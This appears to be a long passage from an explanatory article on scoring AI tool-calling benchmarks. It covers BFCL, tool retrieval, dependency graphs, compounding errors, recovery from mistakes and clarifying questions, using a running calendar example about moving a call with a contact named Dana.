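A total can also be low because someone skipped part of the test. Gorilla warns that the software counts any category a tester hasn't run as zero. *TOUMAII* (2026) reports that Granite 4.1 3B, a small IBM model, scored 87.04% on non-live cases but 37.76% in total. The researchers did not properly run the web search category, which needs an outside service, and the total seems to include a score of 1% for it. If the model had matched its memory score (33.55%) on web search, its total would have been about 44%.

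### Telling a wrong tool from a wrong argument

Even within a single category, one score combines two skills. BFCL passes a call only if both the tool and the arguments are right. Suppose that two assistants each handle 100 requests that need one call:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tool | 95 | 80 |
| Chose the right tool and got every argument right | 76 | 76 |
| Combined score | 76% | 76% |
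| Argument accuracy when the tool was right | 80% (76 of 95) | 95% (76 of 80) |

The combined scores are the same, but the assistants need different fixes. Assistant A usually picks the right tool but fills in its arguments incorrectly, so its developer might add examples of correct dates and times to the schemas. Assistant B may be confusing `create_event` with `update_event`, so clearer descriptions of what each tool is for would help it more.

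The last row isn't a perfectly fair comparison because it leaves out the 20 requests for which Assistant B chose the wrong tool, and those may have had the hardest arguments.

*UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines separate measures for the two skills. Its "flexible precision" is the share of a model's calls that name a correct tool, averaged over the cases. Its "strict parameter accuracy" is the share that have both the right tool name and the right argument values, so despite its name it scores both skills together. In the example above, Assistant A would get 0.95 on the first measure and 0.76 on the second. When each case needs one call, dividing the second number by the first gives the argument accuracy in the last row of the table.

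Another measure, "strict precision", requires the right number of calls and the right tool name for each, but ignores the arguments, so an assistant that moved lunch instead of the call with Dana would still get full marks. *UniToolCall* uses this measure for its main result. A small model that Liang and colleagues had trained scored 93.0% when choosing among 20 tools, beating several leading commercial models, which ran with reasoning turned off or in faster versions.

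Liang and colleagues try to avoid false fails with a "flexible" version of argument accuracy. If the values don't match exactly, the scorer calculates ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order, and accepts a score of 0.7 or more. This would help with the dentist's title, but it can also let serious mistakes pass. If the reference message is "Your call is now at 13:00" and the model writes "Your call is now at 15:00", five of the six words match, so the score is about 0.83 and the scorer would accept a message that gives Dana the wrong time.

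Overall totals can hide even larger changes. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), one round of extra training lowered a small model's accuracy on BFCL's non-live cases by 57 points, from 88% to about 31%. The same training raised its score on non-live irrelevance cases by 7 points and on basic multi-turn cases by 9.5. A model that had become less likely to call tools might show some of this pattern. Non-live cases make up 10% of the version 4 total, so the 57-point drop alone would lower that total by only 5.7 points.

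### Finding tools in a large catalogue

BFCL's single-request cases don't test the choice of tool very hard, since the model usually sees only a few options. Before the extra training in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, the model scored 95.5% on simple Python cases, where it had no choice of tool, and 94.5% on cases with several tools.

Real catalogues can be far larger. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform, Arcade, with about 8,200 tools. The tools' schemas total roughly 1.76 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads), more than any model in the study could take in at once. A harness with this many tools has to search the catalogue first and show the model only the best matches, so the model can't call a tool that the search misses.

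A standard measure for this in search engines is recall, the share of the relevant items that a search returns. Recall@10 counts only the first ten results. Partee and colleagues point out that recall can be misleading for tools. Someone who wants to edit an entry in a task tracker needs one tool to find the entry and another to edit it. If the search returns only the second, recall is 50%, but the task fails. The same would happen if a search returned `update_event` without `list_events`. This is common, since 504 of the 1,181 tools in Arcade's own toolkits need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply.

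A stricter measure, completeness@10, gives a task 1 if the first ten results include every tool it needs, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two tasks need two tools each. One search program finds both tools for the first task and neither for the second, while another finds one tool for each task. Both have an average recall of 50%, but completeness is 50% for the first program and zero for the second, which matches the share of tasks an assistant could finish with each.

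ToolRet is the main public test of this kind of search. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, merging the tools and requests from more than 30 existing datasets. The version that Partee and colleagues used has 7,961 queries and 44,453 tools, including web services, code functions and tools for particular apps. Each query comes with a list of the tools it needs. The test measures only whether a search program finds those tools, and no model makes any calls.

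Every search program that Shi and colleagues tested had a completeness@10 below 35% when given only the query. One reason for the low scores is that requests and tool descriptions share few words. For example, a user who wants to know if they're free on Friday may never say "list" or "events".

Completeness rose to almost 49% for the best program when each query came with an extra instruction, such as to look for tools that turn audio into text. GPT-4o wrote these instructions to fit the correct tools, so they reveal part of the answer. A real harness would have to write them without knowing the correct tools.

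Merging so many datasets also creates false fails. A query from one dataset may have an equally good tool in another, but ToolRet accepts only the original answer. Shi and colleagues defend this by arguing that similar tools often differ in useful details, such as whether a search tool can filter by language. This is true of some tools, but the answers in each original dataset were chosen without comparison to tools in the other datasets.

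In October 2026, Partee and colleagues reported that Arcade's system found every needed tool for 45.2% of ToolRet's queries. The figure for BM25, a standard method that ranks results by the words they share with the query, was 28.8%. Arcade was testing its own product, but it ran both methods in the same set-up. This matters because scores from different set-ups are hard to compare. For example, BM25's recall on web tools was 40.4% in Arcade's set-up and 24.6% in the original study.

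Better search seems to help with whole tasks. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 tools from a search program instead of the hand-picked tools in ToolBench, its pass rate on one group of tasks fell from 62.0% to 50.6%. Partee and colleagues found that the way an agent words its searches can also cause failures. In 327 sessions with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the first search returned every necessary tool 93% of the time. Of the 24 tools that the first searches missed, ten turned up later, when Codex searched for a part of the task that it had left out at first.

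### Similar tools and longer lists

Showing the model more tools makes the right one more likely to be among them, but also gives the model more chances to choose a wrong one. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking separately whether the model was shown the right tool, whether it chose that tool, and whether the call worked.

One study pooled 370 functions from BFCL's simple cases into one catalogue. A program ranked the functions for each request, and a second program decided how many of the top-ranked functions to show. A fixed list of the top 50 included the right function for 90.8% of requests. The lists chosen by the second program averaged about seven functions and included the right one for 90.3% of requests.

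To compare lists of different lengths, Repantis and colleagues use a measure called bits-over-random, *log₂(P_obs / P_rand)*. *P_obs* is how often the list includes the right tool, and *P_rand* is how often a random list of the same length would. Each extra bit means the ratio between them doubles. Fifty random functions out of 370 would include the right one 13.5% of the time, so the long list scores about 2.7 bits. A random list as short as the adaptive ones would include it about 2% of the time, so the adaptive lists score about 5.5 bits.

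Shorter lists also helped the model choose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time with adaptive lists and 87.1% when it always saw five tools. When the right tool was on the list but not at the top, those rates fell to 76.8% and 60.9%. On tools from ToolBench, however, a fixed list of five included the right tool more often than adaptive lists did, at 64.7% compared with 61.9%.

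Some of these wrong choices may not be real mistakes. The pooled catalogue includes both `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, and a user would hardly care which one the model called. A test author who adds similar tools has to check that each added tool is wrong for the request.

The distractors in *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) meet this condition more clearly. Its catalogue of 100 invented tools includes `create_event` as a distractor for requests that need an update, and `update_event` as a distractor before the model has the event's identifier. The second is unusual because it would be the correct tool once the model had the identifier.

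The number of tools seems to matter less than how similar they are. When Partee and colleagues compared their search system with a fixed list of 100 tools, Codex completed 276 of 327 sessions with the search and 273 with the full list, so the long list did little harm. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy. The researchers attribute this to near-duplicates, such as two versions of a heat calculation that start from slightly different assumptions. *ToolMATH* (2026) varied the similarity of the distractor tools across five levels. Accuracy fell as tasks needed more steps, even when all the right tools were available, and very similar distractors made it fall faster, especially on the longest tasks.

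## Scoring chains of dependent calls

For a dependent chain like the request about Dana, the scorer needs a record of which calls depend on which. Checking each call separately isn't enough, because a call can be correct in itself but come too early, or use a value that an earlier mistake made wrong.

### A solution as a graph

A graph can represent this record, with each call as a point and an arrow from it to any later call that needs its result. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* writes the graph as *G = (C, E)*, where *C* is the set of calls and *E* is the set of arrows. The arrows can't form a loop, since no call can depend on its own result. An assistant can still use the same tool twice because each call is a separate point, as *PowerDAG* (2026) explains for a system that analyses electricity grids.

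The request to move the call with Dana and tell her has four calls and three arrows:

```
list_events -----> update_event -----> send_message

^
search_contacts ----------------------------+
```

Two of the arrows carry identifiers, `ev_203` to `update_event` and `c_17` to `send_message`. The third, from `update_event` to `send_message`, only requires that the message be sent after the event has been moved.

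The contact search can go anywhere before the message, so three orders are valid:

1. `list_events`, `update_event`, `search_contacts`, `send_message`
2. `list_events`, `search_contacts`, `update_event`, `send_message`
3. `search_contacts`, `list_events`, `update_event`, `send_message`

A scorer that uses one of these as its fixed reference rejects the other two, even though all three give the user the same result. The assistant could also make the two lookups in a single response, since no arrow connects them.

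Mistakes in the graph cause scoring mistakes. If the author forgets the arrow from `update_event` to `send_message`, six orders fit the graph, including three in which Dana gets her message before the event moves. An unnecessary arrow causes false fails instead. One from `list_events` to `search_contacts`, for example, would rule out the third order. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) notes that when software runs calls from such a graph, a missing arrow can crash the run, while an extra one only slows it down. An extra arrow is more serious in a scorer because it fails correct work.

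Language models aren't reliable enough to draw these arrows alone. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026) cites an earlier result in which models given only the tools' documentation classified dependencies correctly 42.3% to 70.0% of the time. Many apparent dependencies also aren't strict. *ParaAgent* (2026) describes a library of 50,011 tools in which language models voted on possible arrows. They accepted 43,087 "hard" arrows, where the later tool needs a value or state from the earlier one, and 104,416 "soft" ones, where the order is usual but can vary. A scorer that enforced the soft arrows could reject many good runs.

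A graph's author can check it in two practical ways. *ToolGraph* uses the first, which is to run a later call with and without the earlier one and compare the outcomes. In the Dana case, this would confirm the two arrows that carry identifiers but could miss the third, because the message goes out either way. The second is to collect runs known to be good and see if they all fit the graph. If one doesn't, the graph probably has an unnecessary arrow.

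### What each scoring rule rewards

A scorer can require the exact reference sequence, count the share of calls that are correct, or give credit for correct arrows in the graph. The table shows how four attempts at the Dana request score under each rule. The reference sequence is the first of the three valid orders. An arrow counts as correct only if both of its calls are correct and in the right order.

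| Attempt | Fixed sequence | Calls correct | Arrows correct | Whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches contacts, lists events, moves the call, sends the message | Fail | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | Pass |
| Lists events, searches contacts, sends the message, moves the call | Fail | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | Fail |
| Lists events, moves `ev_205` by mistake, searches contacts, sends the message | Fail | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | Fail |
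| Lists events, moves the call, searches contacts, stops | Fail | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | Fail |

Scoring against the fixed sequence fails all four attempts, including the first, which has no errors. The share of correct calls can't distinguish the first attempt from the second, which messages Dana too early. In every row, requiring the whole graph gives the verdict a careful expert would give.

Partial scores help a developer find where a run went wrong, but they don't measure harm. The last two attempts get the same partial scores, although one disrupts a budget review and the other only leaves a message unsent.

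Partial credit is also useful in training. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) used graduated rewards to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on travel-booking chains. The model's accuracy on BFCL's web search tasks rose from 3.5% to 10.5%, even though those tasks use entirely different tools.

A scorer can also work without a reference path. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each call can run in the state the model has actually reached. The tool must be available, the arguments must fit the schema, any identifiers must still be valid, and the tool's other preconditions must hold. The scorer records the first call that fails any of these conditions and whether the run reached the goal anyway.

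In one set-up, GPT-5.4 followed an unchecked plan and succeeded on 94% of 200 multi-turn BFCL tasks, but every call was executable in only 47% of its runs. Of the 53% of runs with at least one bad call, about 89% or more must therefore have recovered and succeeded. When a verifier checked the plan first, the share of fully executable runs rose to 94%. A test of the final outcome alone would show little of this difference, though failed calls can waste time and money.

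A call can be executable without being correct. Moving `ev_205` passes this check because the budget review exists and the assistant can move it. The check is a useful addition to a test of the outcome, but it can't replace one.

### Three tests of dependent chains

NESTFUL, ComplexFuncBench and ToolComp all test chains of dependent calls. They differ in whether the model sees results between calls and in how freely it can choose its own sequence of calls.

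In the main set-up of *NESTFUL*, the model has to write the whole chain in advance. Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024), in *NESTFUL*, collected 1,861 tasks with functions that a program can run. Most are mathematics problems, which need 5.1 calls on average, and the rest use general Python functions and need 2.1. The model doesn't know any results yet, so it gives each one a label and uses the label in later calls. One task asks for the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet. In simplified notation, the reference answer is:

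```
var_0 = square_area(3.4)
var_1 = divide(var_0, 2)
var_2 = divide(var_1, pi)
var_3 = sqrt(var_2)
```

The result is 1.3564 feet. A model could also divide by pi first and then by 2 and get the same radius, but its calls would not match the reference. Basu and colleagues therefore report two scores. A full match requires the reference sequence, while the win rate only requires that the calls run and produce the right final answer. GPT-4o fully matched the reference on 28% of tasks and had a win rate of 60%.

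Some models had the opposite pattern. The tool-calling model xLAM-8x22b fully matched the reference sequence on 17% of tasks but had a win rate of only 6%. A sequence that matches the reference should produce the reference answer, so the matcher may ignore something the calls need to run, such as the labels.

Win rates depended heavily on the shape of the graph. The best models won about 75% of the tasks with a single dependency, and far fewer of those with two or more. They also did worse when one call needed the outputs of two others. Some models did better when they saw each result before writing the next call. Mixtral-8x22B's win rate rose from 7% to 30%, but DeepSeek-V3's rose only from 43% to 46%.

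More recent results suggest that picking the right functions is easier than getting the whole chain right. In August 2026, *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* reported that Qwen3-8B scored 0.979 out of 1 for naming the right functions, but had a full match on only 24.6% of tasks and a win rate of 34.5%. This is consistent with the survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), which found that failures on such tasks often come from building the wrong dependency graph. However, scores from different studies may not be comparable. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) changed how it processed NESTFUL's tasks and warns against comparing its numbers with the original ones.

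*ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets the model work step by step through 1,000 travel-booking tasks, which use 43 functions from Booking.com and average 5.07 calls each. Annotators recorded the shortest path to each answer and removed anything that would allow another path. For example, if a search for New York returned several location identifiers, they kept only one. This makes it much fairer to score models against a fixed reference, but real search results are rarely this unambiguous.

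The scorer accepts a call if it is identical to a reference call, returns the same result, or has the same meaning according to GPT-4o (for example, with "NY" in place of "New York"). The model then receives the recorded result. After a wrong call, it receives an error message and can try again.

The scorer also allows some freedom in the order of calls. It keeps a list of the calls it would currently accept, starting with those in the reference's first step. Whenever the model makes one of these calls, the scorer removes it from the list and adds the calls from the next step. Under this rule, the list for the Dana request would start with `list_events` and `search_contacts`, and all three valid orders would pass. But after two separate lookups, one after the other, both `update_event` and `send_message` would be on the list, so the assistant could message Dana before moving the event and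 still pass. The travel tasks probably avoid most such errors, because a later call usually needs an identifier that the model doesn't have yet.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed slightly more of the tasks than GPT-4o (61.0% compared with 60.5%), but GPT-4o got slightly more of its calls right (80.6% compared with 79.3%), so the two scoring rules rank the models differently. Wrong argument values were the main problem for all four models that Zhong and colleagues examined closely, and made up 78.8% of Qwen2.5-72B's errors. Newer models do much better. In March 2026, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Model Evaluation* (2026) reported a score of 90.8% on a version with spoken requests, up from 71.5% for the company's previous model.

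*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) lets a model take any route to its final answer, which GPT-4 Turbo then compares with a reference answer. People and a language model wrote the 485 requests, all of which need dependent calls. About 85% of them require at least three calls and about 20% require seven or more, according to Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Enterprise)*. For the reference answers, a model proposed one step at a time, and an annotator approved or corrected each step before the model continued.

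The annotators' work also produced 1,731 labelled steps. A tested model sees an incorrect step next to the annotator's correction and has to say which is better, so this test doesn't score the calls the model makes itself. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly 80.2% of the time but got 61.8% of the final answers right. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.8% on final answers and 57.6% on choosing steps, not far above the 50% it could get by guessing.

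Scale AI's ToolComp has two parts. The Enterprise part has 287 requests and 11 tools, and o1 had the best score, 70.1%. Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Chat)* describes the other part, which has 198 requests and gives the model only Google Search and Python. The best score there was 63.5%, from o3-mini. Twenty models share first place in the Enterprise standings, with scores as low as 59.4%, because the test is too small to separate them and their margins of error are more than five points either way. Scale AI last updated those standings in July 2025 and now lists them as legacy, but researchers were still using ToolComp in November 2026, when the *ToolGraph* study appeared. Nath and colleagues planned to publish all the data by the end of 2026, which would make leaks into training data more likely.

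### How errors compound

A model that usually gets single calls right can still fail most long chains. If each call is correct with probability *a*, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all *n* calls are correct is *aⁿ*. For eight calls at 95% each, this is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

| Accuracy per call | 4 calls | 8 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 12% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 36% |
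| 99% | 96% | 92% | 82% |

A model would need to get 99.4% of its calls right to complete a chain of eight calls 95% of the time. Improving per-call accuracy from 95% to 99% more than doubles the success rate on chains of twenty calls, though the gain may look small on a test of single calls.

The formula can underestimate how many tasks a model completes. On ComplexFuncBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 79.3% of its calls right, and the average task needed about five calls. The formula gives a completion rate of about 31%, but the model completed 61% of the tasks. One likely reason is that mistakes cluster in the hardest tasks, leaving the others without errors. Another is that the model could correct a call after an error message, while the formula treats every mistake as final.

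The estimate can also be too optimistic if the accuracy per call was measured in short tests and the model becomes less accurate as the conversation grows. A developer who only knows that long chains fail more often can't tell whether the model is making more new mistakes or its earlier mistakes are causing later calls to fail.

### New mistakes and inherited ones

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, separate these two causes by giving each model the same tasks in two ways. In one, a program replaces the model's earlier calls and results with the correct ones, so that every call starts from a clean history. The share of correct calls under this condition is *p*. In the other, the model continues from its own earlier calls, including any mistakes, and the share of correct calls is *g*. The loss from earlier mistakes is then

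*L = 1 − g/p*

For example, if *p* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.6, *L* is 0.25, so the model loses a quarter of its accuracy because of its own earlier mistakes. If *p* and *g* are equal, *L* is zero.

The tasks, from August 2026, are artificial. At each step the model has a whole number and must pass it to one of two tools. An even number should go to the tool listed first, and an odd number to the other. The tool multiplies the number by one constant, adds another, and returns the remainder after dividing by a third, which becomes the number for the next step. The schemas don't include the constants that differ between tools, so the model can only learn what a tool returns by calling it. The depth of a task is the number of steps in its chain.

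These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all the calls at each depth:

| Depth | Clean history (*p*) | Own history (*g*) | Loss (*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 |

Accuracy falls slowly as chains get longer when the model is given a clean history, but falls sharply when it works from its own. At depth 6, the model's accuracy with its own history is more than two-thirds lower than with a clean one. Allam-2-7b, another small model, had nearly the same loss at that depth, 0.684.

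Compounding explains most of this. If a model gets each call right with probability 0.572, the chance of an unbroken run is 0.572 after one call, 0.572² after two, and so on down to about 0.035 after six. These six probabilities average 0.21, close to the measured 0.179. But this calculation gives a model no credit for anything it does after its first mistake, so the close fit is a sign of a problem with the scoring.

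### Why a fixed reference hides recovery

Noorain and colleagues wanted to know how often a model recovers from a mistake. They found 580 wrong steps that had another step after them, and the next step was never correct. The scoring rule made almost any other result impossible, so this is not strong evidence that the models never recover.

Suppose that a model holds 40,216, which is even, and wrongly calls the second tool. The numbers here are invented.

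| Step | Reference answer | Model's call | Match with the reference | Judged from the number the model holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First tool with 40,216 (returns 18,402) | Second tool with 40,216 (returns 71,935) | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | First tool with 18,402 | Second tool with 71,935 | Wrong | Correct |

At step 2 the model follows the rule, since 71,935 is odd. But the reference value is 18,402, which the model has never seen and can't calculate without the hidden constants. It could match the reference only by coincidence, with a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per step, or 0.0058 expected matches over 580 steps. A model that went back to following the rule after a fifth of its mistakes would therefore get the same score as one that never did.

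The same problem affects any estimate of how much a mistake harms later calls. Noorain and colleagues define the severity of this harm as the relative drop in accuracy once the history contains a mistake. None of the 869 steps with such a history matched the reference, so severity is exactly 1 for any language model that makes mistakes, however well it continues. Yet the researchers fitted a standard statistical model and got estimates of 0.92 for one language model and 0.73 for another. The usual checks on the fit showed nothing wrong, so a researcher relying on them could have published either number as a finding.

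Noorain and colleagues think this applies to any scorer that matches calls or results against a fixed reference, which seems too broad for ordinary tools. If the assistant in the Dana case lists Wednesday's events by mistake, it can call `list_events` again for Tuesday and still get `ev_203`. A scorer that permits extra calls would detect this recovery, but one that compares calls position by position would not. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested their result on tasks like those in BFCL, where a model may be able to find the reference value again.

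### Scoring from the value the model holds

The rule in the last column of the table fixes this. A call is scored as correct if it is the right next step from the value the model actually has, even if the reference has a different value at that point. Noorain and colleagues call this conditional-on-state scoring. They had saved every response, so they could rescore the existing runs without making new calls.

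Calls with a clean history got the same score under both scoring rules, as they should. For calls after a mistake, the estimated severity fell from 1 under the fixed reference to 0.149 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.316 for Allam-2-7b. Both models therefore applied the rule less accurately after a mistake, but far more accurately than the fixed reference indicated. The exact severities are uncertain because the margins of error are wide (0.021 to 0.268 and 0.066 to 0.503, respectively).

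Conditional scoring also has drawbacks. The correct call now depends on each model's earlier calls, so the test author has to write a rule that works out the answer instead of storing a fixed one. A good score also no longer means that the user got what they wanted. If an assistant looks up the wrong day, finds a different call with Dana and moves that one correctly, conditional scoring counts one mistake and one correct tool call, even though the call the user meant hasn't moved. Noorain and colleagues report both scores and keep the match with the reference as their main one. For a working assistant, it would make sense to pass or fail each run on its outcome and use conditional scores to find the tool call that needs fixing.

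The study's evidence is narrow. The large losses come from two small open models, and one of them, Allam-2-7b, wasn't really doing the task, since it chose the first tool more often for odd numbers than for even ones. The other three models scored at or near the maximum. Qwen3.6-27B made no mistakes in 298 steps with its own history, so it had no errors to recover from, and gpt-oss-120b made only one new mistake. Llama 3.3 70B appeared unaffected by its own errors at depth 4, but six of its seven errors there came at the last step, where they couldn't affect later steps. At depth 6 it had a loss of 0.190, based on only 12 tasks.

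The tasks also leave out most of what makes arguments difficult in real tool calls. The only argument was a number that the model had just seen and had to copy, so all 389 mistakes the models made with a clean history were wrong choices of tool. The researchers designed a version that required the model to transform the number first, but they didn't run it. In the Dana case, the assistant has to pick one identifier out of three and work out a free time after lunch, and it could get both wrong even if it called the right tools in the right order.

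## Carrying information between tools when the request is ambiguous

Ordinary requests rarely supply every argument directly, and some leave out a value altogether.

### How a value reaches a call

A correct argument can reach a call by five routes. The examples use the assistant with five tools.

| Route | Example | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the request | `name="Dana"` in `search_contacts` | Searching for "my call with Dana" |
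| Taken from an earlier tool result | `event_id="ev_203"`, from `list_events` | Taking `ev_205` from the same list |
| Reformatted | "Half past one" becomes `13:30` | Writing `01:30` |
| Filled from a default | `duration_min` left out, so the event lasts 30 minutes | Leaving it out when the user asked for an hour |
| Inferred | `start="13:00"`, because lunch ends then | Using 12:00, when lunch starts |

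Context transfer means taking a value from an earlier tool result, or from earlier in the conversation, and using it correctly in a later call.

An assistant that moves the call to 13:00 may have read the end of lunch from the calendar or simply assumed that lunch ends at one o'clock. A test author can tell which it did by adding a version of the case in which lunch runs from 12:30 to 13:30. An assistant that only assumed will still choose 13:00, which is now in the middle of lunch.

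The assistant may also need several steps to work out what a single word refers to. To "tell her", it has to connect "her" to Dana and then find Dana's identifier. In the version with two Danas, the search returns both `c_17` and `c_31`, and neither the request nor the calendar shows which Dana is on the call.

### Look it up, infer it or ask

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have more than one reading, from underspecified ones, which are clear but leave out something the model needs. "Tell Dana" is ambiguous if the user's address book lists two Danas, while "Move my call with Dana" is underspecified because it gives no new time. The paper suggests that ambiguity is easier to notice because the competing readings are in the request itself, but in the first example the assistant finds the second Dana only when it searches the address book.

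An assistant has three acceptable ways to fill a gap:

- **Look it up** if a tool can supply the value, as with the event's identifier.
- **Infer it** if the user would be happy with any value that fits, as with the exact time after lunch.
- **Ask** if the possible values lead to different results, no tool can settle the matter, and a wrong guess would do harm. This is the right response to the two Danas.

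Searching before asking the user usually makes sense, since a search requires no effort from them and may make the question unnecessary.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) argues that an assistant should ask when the expected benefit outweighs the downsides of interrupting the user, delaying the work and losing some of their trust. A simple way to write this is *p × h > c*, where *p* is the chance that the best guess is wrong, *h* is the harm a wrong guess would do, and *c* is the harm done by asking. With two equally likely Danas, *p* is 0.5, and *h* is high because the assistant can't unsend a message. For the exact time after lunch, both are low. The paper doesn't put numbers on the downsides of asking, so a test author has to judge them case by case.

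An assistant that infers a value can still tell the user what it assumed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies AI research assistants, sorts responses to vague requests by whether the assistant asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. A user who reads "I've moved it to 13:00, straight after lunch" can correct the time, but stating an assumption is less useful after a message has gone to the wrong person.

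A wrong guess can do damage even if the user corrects it at once. In a case from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asks to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The model adds Apple. When the user then names Zeta Corp, the model adds it but leaves Apple on the list.

Pu and colleagues measured how much questions help. They started with tasks that models could already do, and a language model deleted one or two important details from each. The tested model could then send questions to a simulated user who knew the deleted details. These are results for 100 altered tasks from *MCP-Atlas*, where a model succeeded if at least one of its three attempts passed:

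| Model | Success without questions | Success with questions | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked roughly twice as many questions to do so. A test that reports only success would not show this difference, which users would notice.

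The number of questions a model asks also depends on how the prompt describes the user. When the prompt described a user who was waiting to answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When it described a busy executive, the model asked 124, and its average gain in partial credit fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. A test author should therefore choose one description of the user's availability and use it for every model.

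### When two readings are reasonable

Suppose the reference answer for the case with two Danas is a message to `c_17`. An assistant that guesses which Dana the user means will pass or fail by luck, but one that asks will always fail, even though asking is the careful choice. Test authors have three main ways to avoid this.

A test can accept several answers when a request is ambiguous. This works for the time of the call, but not for choosing between the two contacts named Dana, because a scorer that accepted both would pass the assistant whichever one it guessed.

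A test can require the assistant to ask a question. In the watchlist case, the reference answer for the first turn contains no calls, so any call counts as a mistake. A test writer can make more cases like this by deleting a required argument from a complete request. The scorer should also check what the assistant asks, because "Shall I go ahead?" doesn't help identify Dana. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) makes such checks easier by storing a list of possible goals with each request. Its ambiguous requests use verbs like "handle" or "take care of", which could mean several things.

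Test authors can also remove the ambiguity, as Zhong and colleagues did in *ComplexFuncBench*. Here, the author could delete the second Dana or add a surname to the request, but the test would then no longer show how the assistant handles ambiguity.

It can be hard to know in advance which missing details an assistant needs to ask about, so Pu and colleagues ran models on each altered task several times. They classed the missing detail as critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded but the outcomes varied, and benign if all the runs reached the same successful result. They also removed tasks that had turned into different but complete requests. For example, "Find me all users" is a complete request even if the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34.

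This is more reliable than an author's intuition, but the labels depend on the models in the trial. A better model might find a "critical" detail by searching more thoroughly, and a scorer that required a question would then wrongly fail it. Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording can be harder for models than a missing detail. Models often made confident but wrong assumptions about a phrase like "the file", while a missing detail was sometimes easier for them to notice.

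### Incomplete and changing requests

Users often give details over several messages and change their minds. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 109 conversations, with 313 user turns and 86 APIs in total. Human annotators wrote the conversations, each playing both the user and the assistant. Almost every conversation had to include a particular difficulty, such as an unclear goal, a missing argument, more information than the tool needs, or a user who corrects the goal.

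In one conversation, the user is a personal assistant who wants to book their boss a flight from Manila to Naples on 14 July. The annotator playing the AI assistant looks up the airport, finds the one in Italy and lists two flights. The user then explains that they meant Naples, Florida. The correct next step is to change the destination but keep the departure city and date.

As in the clean-history runs of Noorain and colleagues, the tested model continues from a correct version of the conversation, here the annotators', and has to produce the next call. The model therefore has to follow the annotators' choices, and one that asked "Italy or Florida?" before looking up the airport would presumably lose the point for that step.

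Amazon's researchers built the test, and Amazon's Nova Pro scored highest, at just over 40%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 35.5%. Nova Pro scored 52.6% when a user's message needed one call but 17.3% when it needed two in a row. Every model scored zero on chains of four or more calls, though there were only 22 of those. The models all date from 2024, so newer ones would probably score higher.

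Alkhouli and colleagues also checked whether models asked for information when the annotators did. In the 110 turns where the annotators asked the user something, Llama 3.1 70B made a tool call instead 81 times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29 times. Some of these calls may have been sensible lookups, but the large gap between the two models suggests that Llama often acted without enough information.

The calls also contained invented values. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the conversation supported each argument and accepted 72.4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. It accepted only 83.1% of the human annotators' arguments, so Claude was closer to the human standard than the 72.4% suggests.

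*HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is larger and focuses on phone assistants. Its 1,063 tools are based on popular apps, and its requests are modelled on real user logs in which 76% of queries were shorter than ten tokens. It includes 3,240 incomplete requests. In other cases, the user answers only one of several questions, changes a value, switches to a new goal, or refers to information elsewhere, such as "the time mentioned in the Facebook post".

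At every turn, the model has to write as much of the call as it can, even if some values are missing. A simple program can then compare this provisional call with the schema and work out what to ask next. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model to work this way, it completed 84% of 100 test conversations, compared with 68% when the same model was trained to write the questions itself.

Provisional calls also show when a model invents arguments. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of invented arguments was 36.8% on the first turn, when most details were missing, and 15.2% on the last. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 8.5% to 6.6%. A test that scored only the finished call would miss most of the arguments Llama invented.

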